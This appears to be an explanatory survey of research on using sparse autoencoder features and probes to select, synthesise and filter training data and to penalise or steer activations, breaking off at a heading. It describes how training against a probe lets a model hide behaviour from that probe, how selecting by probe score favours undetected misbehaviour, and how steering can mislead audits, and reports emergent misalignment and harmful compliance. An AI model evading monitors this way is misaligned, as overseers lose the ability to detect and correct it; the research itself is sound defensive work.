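Large instruction-tuning datasets contain a lot of repetition. A developer who wants to train on a small part of one needs examples that differ from each other, and SAE features offer a way to measure this. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, trained an SAE with 131,072 features on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted a feature as active when its value exceeded 10. Their greedy coverage rule works as follows:

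1. Sort the examples by instruction length, longest first, and start with an empty set T of covered features.
2. Take the next example q and find T_q, the set of features it activates.
3. Keep q if |T ∪ T_q| > |T|, meaning that at least one of its features is new, and add its features to T. Otherwise skip it.
4. If the list ends before there are enough examples, empty T and go through the skipped examples again.

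If four examples activate the features {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, the rule keeps the first, skips the second because it adds no new features, and keeps the other two because they add features 4 and 5. One new feature is enough, so adding fifty gives an example no advantage over adding one.

For larger selections, Yang and colleagues also tried a similarity rule that keeps an example if it activates less than 80% of the features in T. Because T keeps growing and a single example can activate only a limited number of features, nearly every example soon passes, and the rule mostly follows the length order.

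They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on selections from two datasets, Alpaca (52,000 examples) and WizardLM (70,000). They then tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword three times. The table gives the percentage of instructions the model followed under the more lenient scoring. Training on each full dataset gave 48.7% for Alpaca and 52.0% for WizardLM.

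| Selection method | Alpaca 1,000 | Alpaca 3,000 | Alpaca 5,000 | WizardLM 1,000 | WizardLM 3,000 | WizardLM 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy coverage | 44.9 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 40.1 | 51.0 | 48.2 |
| Similarity rule | 37.4 | 42.9 | 43.7 | 41.3 | 44.2 | 48.4 |
| Longest instructions | 35.4 | 43.3 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| Variety of intention tags | 30.3 | 35.3 | n/a | 41.1 | 46.2 | 47.4 |

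The greedy rule does strikingly well with 1,000 Alpaca examples and with 3,000 WizardLM examples. Elsewhere it performs about as well as taking the longest instructions, except with 5,000 Alpaca examples, where it does worse. Some of this unevenness may come from training, which used 15 passes over the smaller selections but only 5 over the selections of 5,000. The number of active features correlates with text length at 0.92, so searching for new features favours long texts even without the initial sorting. The greedy rule had a much clearer advantage on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. Its length-corrected win rate was 22.8%, against 9.6% for the best of three other selection methods.

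The obvious control is a random sample, which the main comparison lacks. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage*, include one. Their rule gives each candidate example i a coverage gain,

gain(i) = (1/|Ω_i|) · Σ (k_ij / M_j) · 1/(n_j + 1),

where the sum runs over Ω_i, the features active on the example. Here k_ij is the activation of feature j, M_j is that feature's highest activation in the dataset, and n_j is the number of chosen examples that already activate it. Suppose an example activates two features at half their maximum, one of them new and the other already active in four chosen examples. Its gain is (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/5)/2 = 0.3. The rule adds a quality score between 0 and 1 from a language model and picks the example with the highest total. Gains shrink towards zero as features fill up, so quality decides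 more of the later choices.

Sun and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5 on 10% of Vision-Flan, a dataset of instructions about images. On a scale where training on the full dataset scores 100, random selection scored 95.3 and SAE coverage scored 101.4. The full method, which sorts the inputs into groups and then applies the coverage rule within each group, scored 102.1. On a reasoning dataset with a 15% budget, the full method scored only slightly higher than the best alternative, 102.8 to 102.5. The SAE in these experiments takes embeddings from a separate model as input, so its features describe how that model represents the data and don't directly describe the activations of the model being trained.

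*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the newest selector, picks 50,000 of the 939,000 conversations in the Tulu 3 dataset. It also uses a separate model's embeddings. Each feature earns diminishing credit of roughly t^γ, where t is its total coverage and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, raising a feature's coverage from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the total, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. Coverage alone would reward rare or noisy examples, so the method also weights examples by quality. It then sets quotas for each length range, because the quality scorer gives short examples higher scores.

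This selection beat both 50,000 randomly chosen examples and the full dataset for three sizes of Qwen3 model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, its average score was 0.98 points higher than MIG's, and selection took about a fifth of the time. MIG is a selector that needs a language model to tag every example. Cui and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that elaborate selectors don't always beat random selection on large datasets. The gains here depend on quality scores and length limits as well as features.

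SAE codes can also narrow a dataset to one field, which suits a developer who wants a small specialist model. *FineScope* (Bhattacharyya, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts with about ten examples from a field such as the humanities and retrieves the texts whose SAE codes have the highest cosine similarity to any of them. Models fine-tuned on these texts did better than models trained on the same number of random examples.

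### Writing examples for missing features

Selection can't supply a concept that the dataset lacks. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, therefore use an SAE to find missing features and a language model to write examples for them. They compare a small seed dataset with a large anchor dataset that represents the task:

1. Run both datasets through the model and its SAE. Record each feature that exceeds a threshold on at least one text.
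2. Have a language model read the features' top-activating texts and keep the features relevant to the task. For detecting toxic requests, a feature for questions about robbery counts, while a feature for the word "According" does not.
3. List the relevant features that appear in the anchor data but not in the seed data.
4. For each missing feature, generate a few texts from its description. Choose one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly.
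5. Show this pair to the generator as a demonstration, produce more texts, and keep those that activate the feature most strongly.

Feature activation coverage is the number of relevant features that the generated data activates, divided by the number that the anchor data activates. If the anchor data activates 200 relevant features and the generated data activates 150 of them, coverage is 0.75.

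Models trained on the resulting data did better on all four tasks than models trained on data from seven other synthesis methods. For toxicity detection, the measure was AUPRC, which averages a detector's precision over different levels of recall. Models trained on the new data scored 62.6%, compared with 58.8% for the next-best synthesis method and 49.6% for the full human-labelled dataset. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate was 20.3%, compared with 11.3% for the next-best method.

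Across methods, coverage and toxicity-detection scores correlated at 0.95. On its own, this is weak evidence that coverage caused the higher scores, because the methods differ in many other ways. In a more informative experiment, Li and colleagues fixed the number of synthetic examples at 200 and raised the share of missing features the examples covered from 30% to 100%, and the scores rose at each step. They also caution that features from a single layer may be too simple for tasks that need complex reasoning, citing preliminary results on mathematics and code.

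*Qwen-Scope*, a May 2026 report by Alibaba's Qwen Team, applies a similar procedure to safety training. It accompanies an open suite of 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each group has one SAE per layer, and each SAE has between 32,000 and 128,000 features. The team also used these SAEs in fine-tuning losses and in reinforcement learning.

For the synthesis experiment, the team looked for safety-related features at layer 30 of Qwen3-8B that a seed set of safety examples never activated. A language model turned each feature's description into a direct request and then into disguised versions of it. It also wrote the answers, refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The team kept a request only if it activated the intended feature. The resulting data covered 99.74% of the target features, while the same number of synthetic safety examples written without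 targeting features missed many of them.

The team then fine-tuned the model on 50,000 general examples plus different safety data. In the table, harmful compliance is the percentage of harmful requests the model complies with, and over-refusal is the percentage of harmless requests it refuses. Accuracy is 100 minus the average of the two.

| Added safety data | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Accuracy |
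|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 real | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 real + 4,000 synthetic, no target features | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real + 4,000 synthetic, feature-driven | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |
| 120,000 real | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |

With 8,000 safety examples, feature-driven data comes within one point of the accuracy from 120,000 real examples. Its whole gain over untargeted synthetic data comes from less over-refusal, while harmful compliance is higher, at 24% compared with 20%. The method is useful to a developer whose model refuses too much, though *Qwen-Scope* presents it mainly as a way to extend refusals to rare kinds of harm. On these numbers, a developer who cares most about harmful compliance would prefer the untargeted data.

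### What "exact" coverage means

Li and colleagues measure coverage by counting the SAE features that fire, so the result requires no estimation and is exact relative to the SAE's dictionary. But the count can't show that those features correspond to the concepts a developer cares about.

One SAE might have separate features for robbery, burglary and shoplifting, while another has a single feature for theft. A dataset that mentions only robberies would cover one of the three theft-related features in the first SAE and the only one in the second. Both counts are correct, but a developer using the first SAE would write new examples, while a developer using the second would stop. If neither SAE has a feature for identity theft, neither developer will notice that the dataset lacks examples of it.

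Ghosh and colleagues note that real SAEs differ from one training run to the next. The list of missing features also depends on the activation threshold and on a language model's judgement of relevance. Coverage of 99.74% is an impressive success rate for the generator, but the pipeline kept only texts that activated their target features, and the coverage score then counted those same activations.

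Coverage can still be useful even if it isn't an accurate inventory of concepts. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on synthetic data, features from Llama-3.1-8B led to better toxicity detection than Qwen's own features, by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points depending on which model wrote the data. Qwen's own features should have worked better if coverage directly measured what Qwen lacked. Yang and colleagues also tried an SAE for a different model, and the model trained on their greedy rule's selection scored 2.3 points lower on IFEval with 1,000 Alpaca examples and 0.2 points higher with 3,000. Apparently an SAE only has to produce a varied selection, and several SAEs can do so. The retrained model's performance is therefore better evidence for a selection than the selection's coverage score.

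### Building a filter from a few features

To remove a concept, a developer needs a detector for it. The toxicity classifier in *Qwen-Scope* is about as simple as a detector can be. The Qwen Team took roughly 5,000 examples in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic, and used 4,000 to choose features and 1,000 for testing. For each feature f they computed

Δ_f = P(f fires | toxic) − P(f fires | clean),

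where a feature fires on a text if it is active on any token. A feature that fires on 70% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones has Δ = 0.65. The classifier takes the few features with the highest values, at most ten, and marks a text as toxic if any of them fires. It has no learned weights, and a person can trace each decision to a feature and a token.

On English text, the best layers gave an F1 score above 0.90 in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Using only a tenth of the labelled examples kept about 99% of the performance, averaged over all 13 languages. The features chosen on English text also worked well in Russian and French, but considerably worse in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. They transferred better in the larger model. A developer who filters a multilingual dataset with English features would therefore leave more toxic text in the languages furthest from English.

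Half of the test data was toxic, so the score is higher than it would be on most training data. An F1 of 0.90 is consistent with catching 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. In a dataset of 100,000 texts with 2,000 toxic ones, that classifier would flag 1,800 toxic texts and 9,800 clean ones, so about one in six flagged texts would be toxic. Adding features to the rule also adds false positives. If each of five features independently fires on 2% of clean texts, the rule flags 9.6% of them. A developer should choose the threshold on data with a realistic share of toxic text, and may prefer ranking texts to a yes-or-no rule.

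### Tracing a harmful behaviour to preference data

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri tested removal on a fault that had arisen by accident. They used OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which also released its training data and the checkpoints between training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, with or without a 50-word limit. After DPO, it still refused the request without the limit, but complied 95% of the time with the limit. The same happened with many other harmful requests that included an instruction about length, tone or format, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

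To find the preference pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri computed two kinds of vector. Both use activations from the checkpoint before DPO, averaged over the tokens of a response:

- The behaviour difference vector compares the two checkpoints' responses to the same prompt. It is the activation for the DPO model's response minus the activation for the earlier model's response.
- The datapoint difference vector compares the two responses in a training pair. It is the activation for the accepted response minus the activation for the rejected one.

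The paper's "probe" is an average direction rather than a fitted classifier. It is the mean of the behaviour vectors from 150 prompts on which the earlier checkpoint refused and the DPO model complied. Adding this direction to the earlier model's activations made that model comply with harmful requests, but again only when a formatting instruction was present, so the direction had a causal effect on this specific fault.

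They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by cosine similarity with the probe, b·d/(‖b‖‖d‖), where b is the averaged behaviour vector and d is the pair's difference vector. Suppose b = (2, 1). A pair with d = (1.5, 0.5) scores 3.5/(2.24 × 1.58) = 0.99, so DPO pushes the model almost exactly towards the behaviour. Swapping the pair's labels reverses d and makes the score −0.99. A pair with d = (−1, 2) scores 0, as might happen if its two responses differed only in length.

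In the real data, scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. The highest-scoring examples were harmful or explicit requests where the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-scoring examples, the accepted response refused and the rejected one complied. The institute had built the dataset by collecting answers from a pool of 20 language models, having GPT-4o grade them, and pairing the best answer with another chosen at random. GPT-4o had apparently often graded compliant answers above refusals.

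Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint each time. They measured harmful responses to 120 real user prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more over-refusal |
| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly more over-refusal, small drop in mathematics |
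| Drop all pairs with answers from four source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

Swapping a pair has a larger effect than removing it because a swapped pair trains the model to refuse, while a removed pair no longer affects training. The study's main text reports that removal does not worsen over-refusal, but its appendix reports a slight increase.

The largest reduction came from dropping every pair that contained an answer from any of four source models. The researchers chose the four based on how often each model's accepted answers appeared among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. If all 20 models had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the dataset, compared with 8% for the 30,000 pairs. The most effective set of four came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 behaviour vectors separately and takes the highest similarity. Averaging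 instead can hide a pair that closely matches just one kind of harmful request.

For comparison, Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs with two other methods. A language-model judge, GPT-5-mini, scored how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. A gradient-based method called LESS estimated which pairs would move the model's weights towards the harmful responses. The probe gave the largest reduction when they removed 30,000 pairs, but both other methods did better when they removed the fewest pairs. The judge or the gradient method may therefore suit a developer who can remove only a few examples.

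The probe's ranking took about 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor and cost $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the judge cost $500. The probe's figures exclude the cost of building it. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers had the language model Grok 4 generate 8,000 requests, then sampled 100 responses to each request from each checkpoint, both with and without a formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini then had to score 3.2 million responses, over four times as many as the judge scored in the whole preference dataset. Developers can avoid most of this cost if they already have suitable prompts, but otherwise the judge may be cheaper.

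All this assumes someone has noticed the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri also compared random prompts with random training pairs and grouped them by similarity. The groups included harmful compliance, changes in formatting and longer greetings. They don't claim that this would have revealed the specific role of formatting instructions, but it could give a developer behaviours to investigate.

### Ranking by projection or by influence

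This method builds on *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, which finds directions for traits such as "evil" or sycophancy and uses them to screen fine-tuning data, as well as to steer models during training. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compare its screening score with a cheaper and a more expensive alternative. With v as the trait direction and a(x, y) as the activation for answer y to prompt x, the two inexpensive scores are:

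- **Projection difference**, the *Persona Vectors* score: v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], where y is the training answer and y′ is the answer the model would give already.
- **Vector filter**: v·a(x, y), which omits the model's own answer and so saves the time needed to generate it.

The vector filter and the projection difference can rank examples in opposite orders. If a training answer projects to 3.0 and the model's own answer to 2.9, the vector filter scores the example 3.0, but the projection difference is only 0.1 because the model already behaves that way. If the values for another example are 1.5 and −1.0, the vector filter scores it 1.5, but the projection difference is 2.5. Xiao and Aranguri adapt the projection difference to preference data by replacing the model's own answer with the rejected answer.

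The expensive alternative starts from influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example z had slightly more weight:

influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here φ is a number that measures the behaviour, L(z) is the loss on the example, both gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H contains the second derivatives of the training loss. We ignore H for now and suppose ∇φ = (2, 1) and ∇L(z) = (−1, 0.5). Gradient descent moves the weights along (1, −0.5), which changes φ by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 per unit step, so training on z strengthens the behaviour.

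In the standard method, φ usually depends on one particular output, and the top-ranked examples may only share its wording. Kowal and colleagues instead set φ to the activation along v, and call the result Concept Influence. They show that replacing H and the terms that link weights to activations with identity matrices gives approximately the projection difference. The scores that take little compute are therefore crude versions of Concept Influence that leave out how training changes the weights.

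The researchers tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as incorrect medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half good and half bad, then removed the top-ranked examples and retrained. Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on every dataset. The scores that need less compute did about as well when the training data resembled the test, as with medical advice, but were much less reliable when it didn't. On mathematics problems with faulty solutions, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. Presumably the model doesn't represent a wrong calculation as "evil", even if training on many of them makes the model behave badly.

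Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, which also requires a compute-intensive estimate of H beforehand. On ordinary data, the fastest method was also the best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by people, of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an "evil" score of 0.8. A developer could reasonably start with the vector filter and use the gradient-based methods only for behaviour whose source is not obvious from the text.

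Some bad training examples do more damage than others, and an accurate detector of bad examples may not be the best way to find the most damaging ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model entirely on bad career advice, which made 45% of its test answers misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the data hardly changed that rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

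The safety classifier WildGuard was better than influence scores at identifying the bad examples in a mixture of good and bad advice (AUROC 0.9998 against 0.917), but it was no better at reducing misalignment. The influence scores also worked best for the model that produced them, so reusing another model's ranking will probably help less.

### Auditing data with the filter that cleaned it

Suppose a developer has 100,000 training items, of which 2,000 are bad. A filter catches 80% of the bad items and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. The developer removes everything the filter flags.

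| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Removed | 1,600 | 1,960 | 3,560 |
| Kept | 400 | 96,040 | 96,440 |

Filtering lowers the share of bad items from 2% to 0.41%. If the developer then reruns the filter at the same threshold on the remaining data, it flags nothing, because every item above the threshold has already been removed. It would also flag nothing if it had caught only 10% of the bad items and left 1,800, so the developer can no longer use it to audit this dataset for remaining bad items. Checking 1,000 random items from the kept data would be more informative, and a person who did so would expect to find about four bad ones. Coverage has the same limitation. Once a developer has written examples until nearly every target feature fires, a high coverage score gives no information about what the dictionary left out.

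The remaining 400 items could matter. Paulo and colleagues found that about 300 examples, 5% of one of their datasets, could produce as much misalignment as the whole dataset. But their training data contained only bad advice, and 400 bad items among 96,000 good ones may have much less effect.

The filter may still be useful for auditing the trained model, because filtering puts little direct pressure on the model's representations. The developer computes the scores before training, so the new model can't lower its loss by representing the concept in a way that the filter would miss. A penalty on the model's current activations would reward that kind of change.

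Filtering still has some indirect effects. The model sees fewer clear examples of the concept, so its representation of the concept may drift. It also learns the concept disproportionately from examples that the filter missed. If those are mostly in Amharic, the trained model's bad behaviour may also occur mostly in Amharic, where the same features work poorly. A probe could then miss the behaviour even if the model's representations had hardly changed. Xiao and Aranguri judged their retrained models by their answers, which is the right test of whether removal worked but doesn't show whether the probe could still detect harmful compliance in them.

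Repeating the process also increases the pressure. Suppose the developer filters the data in twenty different ways, trains a model on each version, and keeps the model with the lowest probe score. The probe still puts no pressure on any single training run, but choosing by probe score favours models whose bad behaviour the probe misses.

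## Using features in the loss and in the forward pass

When developers filter data, they compute every score before training starts. They can instead act on the model's activations during training, either by adding a feature readout to the loss or by changing the activations and gradients directly. The optimiser can then adapt to the intervention, so developers have to predict how it will adapt.

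### The gradient of a penalty

The simplest penalty adds a probe's output to the ordinary loss:

L = L_LM + λ·p(h), where p(h) = σ(w·h + b).

L_LM is the next-token loss, h is the activation at the probed layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe's weights w and b stay frozen. To find how the penalty changes with h, write z = w·h + b and apply the chain rule. The derivative of σ(z) is p(1 − p), and the derivative of z with respect to h is w, so

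∂(λp)/∂h = λp(1 − p)·w.

The factor multiplying w is a single number, which is largest when p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the probe becomes confident either way. The direction of the push is always w, so two activations with the same score get the same push, whatever else they contain. The formula has no term for the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and does something unwanted whenever the second coordinate is above 1. Before training, the activation is (2, 2) when the behaviour occurs and (−2, −2) when it doesn't. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 separates the two cases perfectly, with scores of σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(−2) = 0.12. At (2, 2) the penalty's gradient is 0.105λ × (1, 0), so gradient descent lowers the first coordinate without changing the second. If training moves the activation to (−2, 2), the probe's score falls from 0.88 to 0.12, the same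 as for harmless text, but the behaviour is unchanged. A new probe with w = (0, 1) would still separate the two cases, because the second coordinate is still 2 when the behaviour occurs and −2 when it doesn't.

A probe with w = (0.5, 0.5) might have helped. It gives the same scores before training, but the gradient lowers both coordinates, and the behaviour stops once the second falls below 1. This fails if the task rewards the behaviour and L_LM therefore keeps the second coordinate at 2. The optimiser can then still lower the score to 0.12 by moving the first coordinate to −6.

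### What decides the outcome in real models

This failure is possible because real concepts often extend beyond one direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removed a concept's direction from the activations in 472 concept–model pairs. On average, this eliminated 66.3% of the separation between the concept's presence and absence, while removing random directions had almost no effect. About a third of the separation therefore remained in other directions. The true share is probably higher, because the average excludes pairs in which the removal didn't reduce separation at all.

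Whether training uses those other directions depends largely on whether the model can fit its data without the unwanted behaviour. The probe's position also matters, because a penalty at layer 20 sends gradients only to the weights up to that layer. Later layers can learn to recover the behaviour from whatever information reaches them.

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, is pessimistic about using features in the loss. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argues that a gradient through a probe carries so much information that the model can easily shift its representations to where the probe no longer detects them. Penalties on SAE features have nevertheless had some success.

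### Penalising a language feature

Multilingual models occasionally switch language in the middle of an answer. Ordinary fine-tuning does little to prevent this, because the example answers never switch, so the loss never explicitly penalizes switching. The Qwen Team found that the value of a Chinese-language feature rises over the tokens before an unwanted switch to Chinese, and that subtracting the feature's direction just before the switch makes switching rarer.

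For its training experiment, *Qwen-Scope* ranks features by their average value on one language minus their average value on all others. It then adds this term to the fine-tuning loss, multiplied by a strength λ:

L_reduce = average of Σ ReLU(f_s(h) − α_j).

The sum runs over the features s of the language to avoid. The average covers training text in every other language j, and α_j is the feature's average value on language j. These values are taken before the SAE applies its cut-off, so they can be negative. If a Chinese feature averages −1.5 on English text, a value of −0.5 gives a penalty of 1.0 and a value of −2 gives none. As with a probe, each feature's penalty pushes in one fixed direction, but the push stops once the feature falls to α_j.

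The table gives the percentage of answers that switched language after training on 210,000 examples. The comparison column shows the better result from two other methods, one that adds reinforcement learning and one that uses a different penalty.

| Model | Switch to | Ordinary fine-tuning | Better comparison method | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
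| Qwen3-1.7B | Russian | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The team counted switches in the answers themselves, so the improvement is in the behaviour as well as the feature's score. The improvement for Chinese was much smaller in the larger model (31%) than in the smaller one (72%). With 110,000 examples, reinforcement learning did marginally better than the feature penalty on one of the six comparisons. The penalty had mixed effects on general ability, although *Qwen-Scope* concludes that it preserves it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, scores fell by 2.1 points on the knowledge test MMLU and 2.9 on the common-sense test HellaSwag, and rose by 2.4 on a coding test.

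### Blocking emergent misalignment

Preventing a behaviour that the training data encourages is a harder test. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on incorrect financial advice, which made 40% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They wanted the model to learn to give the bad advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere.

They chose the features to penalise by testing their effects:

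1. Compare the original model with a misaligned one on 44 prompts, and shortlist the SAE features at layer 20 whose average activation changed most.
2. Steer the original model along each feature to see whether it becomes misaligned, and steer the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether it recovers.
3. Rank the features that pass by how much they change behaviour before the text becomes incoherent, and keep 20.

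During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty is ReLU(z − z_base)², where z is the feature's activation in the trained model and z_base is its activation in the copy. If z_base is 1.0, the penalty is 0.25 when z is 1.5 and zero when z is 0.5. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies when z falls below z_base instead.

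With a moderate penalty, the misalignment rate fell from 40% to 21%. A penalty a hundred times stronger lowered it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. When the researchers froze the layers after layer 20, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its usual level. Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when they fine-tuned the model on other kinds of bad data. Averaged over six domains, one setting reduced misalignment by 93%, raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points and lowered performance on the intended task by 4% in relative terms. Penalising random features had little or no effect.

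These results come from one pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so the model didn't need to change those layers to get around the penalty. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with the original model's eliminated the misalignment, so the cause lies at or before that layer. When they repeated their search on the model that had become misaligned again, they found new features at layer 20 that could steer it, and penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower. This resembles the two-dimensional example, but with many more directions available.

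### Creating bad examples to learn from

The Qwen Team decided against a penalty for another fault, endless repetition in answers. To find the responsible features, they compared activations on the first and last occurrences of the same repeated token, so that the difference would reflect repetition and not the word. Amplifying these features made normal answers repeat, and suppressing them reduced repetition. But the features were also active when a model correctly repeated a user's question or copied the options of a multiple-choice question, so a penalty could have damaged that ability.

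The team used the features to produce examples of the fault for reinforcement learning. They built on DAPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the group. If one answer in 1,000 loops endlessly, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a loop, and training will hardly ever penalise one. The team therefore steered one answer in each group by adding the repetition feature to the activations, and generated the others normally. If the seven normal answers earn 1 and the steered one loops and earns 0, the average is 0.875, so the loop scores −0.875 and each of the others scores 0.125. Without the steered answer, all the scores would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

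In three Qwen3 models, this reduced endless repetition on about 10,000 held-out prompts to a very low level, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. *Qwen-Scope* shows these rates only as curves, but it gives figures for general ability, which are again mixed. Scores on multilingual mathematics problems rose by 5.6, 2.3 and 5.8 points during training, compared with changes of −0.3, 0.8 and 1.1 points under ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores on instruction-following fell by 1.9, 2.1 and 0.7 points.

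The team had first tried to steer the model towards better answers. That failed because steering couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning and could make the text less fluent. Poor fluency matters less in an example that the model learns to avoid. The method also doesn't directly train the model to change the feature's score, because the reward doesn't include that score.

### Removing a concept while the model learns

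Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. The developer identifies directions for an unwanted concept and removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = Ph, where P = I − VVᵀ.

The gradient with respect to h is P times the gradient with respect to h′, by the chain rule. The edit therefore removes the concept's directions from both the activations passed to later layers and the gradients passed back to earlier layers. After fine-tuning, the developer switches the edit off and hopes the model has learned to do the task without the concept.

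The approach suits data in which a model could use an unwanted concept as a shortcut but also has a better basis for its answer. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tested a similar method on ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text. Blocking SAE features related to artifacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The improvement therefore depended on which features were blocked.

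CAFT seems to do less well when every training example contains the unwanted trait. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared methods in nine experiments of this kind. In one, the training answers were in French and gave reckless advice about extreme sports, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. The comparison included preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's direction during training. On average, CAFT struck a worse balance than preventative steering between learning the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The confidence intervals were wide, and results varied a lot between experiments.

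This is probably because ablation makes such data harder to predict. The model is still trained to produce reckless advice but lacks its usual representation of recklessness, so gradient descent can lower the loss by building another.

### Supplying a trait while the model learns

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in *Persona Vectors*, removes that incentive by providing the trait from outside the model's weights. The developer averages the activations from answers that show the trait and subtracts the average from answers that show its opposite, which gives a vector v. During fine-tuning, the model uses h + εv in place of the activation h at one layer, on every token. The developer stops adding v after fine-tuning.

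A one-dimensional example shows why this might work. Let a be the amount of the trait that the weights produce, and ε the amount that the steering vector adds. If the training data contains an amount of 1, the loss is (a + ε − 1)², and training ends at a = 1 − ε. Without steering (ε = 0), the weights learn the whole trait. With ε = 1, the vector supplies all of it and the weights learn none. With ε = 2, the vector supplies too much, and the weights learn an amount of −1 to offset the excess.

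*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this explanation holds, mainly with an "evil" persona in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A language model scored the trait from 0 to 100. Ordinary fine-tuning on strongly evil answers gave a score of 91.7. Steering lowered it to 63.3 at ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. A random vector of the same length hardly lowered the score, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

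The loss on the training data was lowest at ε = 0.75, where the vector supplied about as much of the trait along v as the data required. At that strength the gradient along v is close to zero, because

dL/dε = Σ v·∂L/∂h_t,

with the sum running over all tokens t. If supplying the right amount were enough, protection should have been nearly complete around this point, but a score of 63.3 at ε = 1 shows that the model was still acquiring most of the trait. Protection kept improving at strengths that raised the loss above its unsteered level. Preventative steering therefore seems to work largely by overshooting. This also explains how it can reduce a trait that a model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued training an evil model on evil data, steering left the score 61 points lower than ordinary training did.

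Overshooting can mislead audits. After researchers trained the model with the vector and then removed the vector, the model's activations had a lower projection onto the "evil" direction than the original model's. An auditor who measured evil by this projection could conclude that the trained model was less evil than the original, even if it still expressed part of the trait.

It also interferes with harmless learning. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, a habit the model was allowed to learn. Ordinary training produced 99.4% capitals. With ε = 2 the figure was 50.8%, and settings that almost completely blocked the evil persona also blocked the capitals.

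### Side effects on refusals

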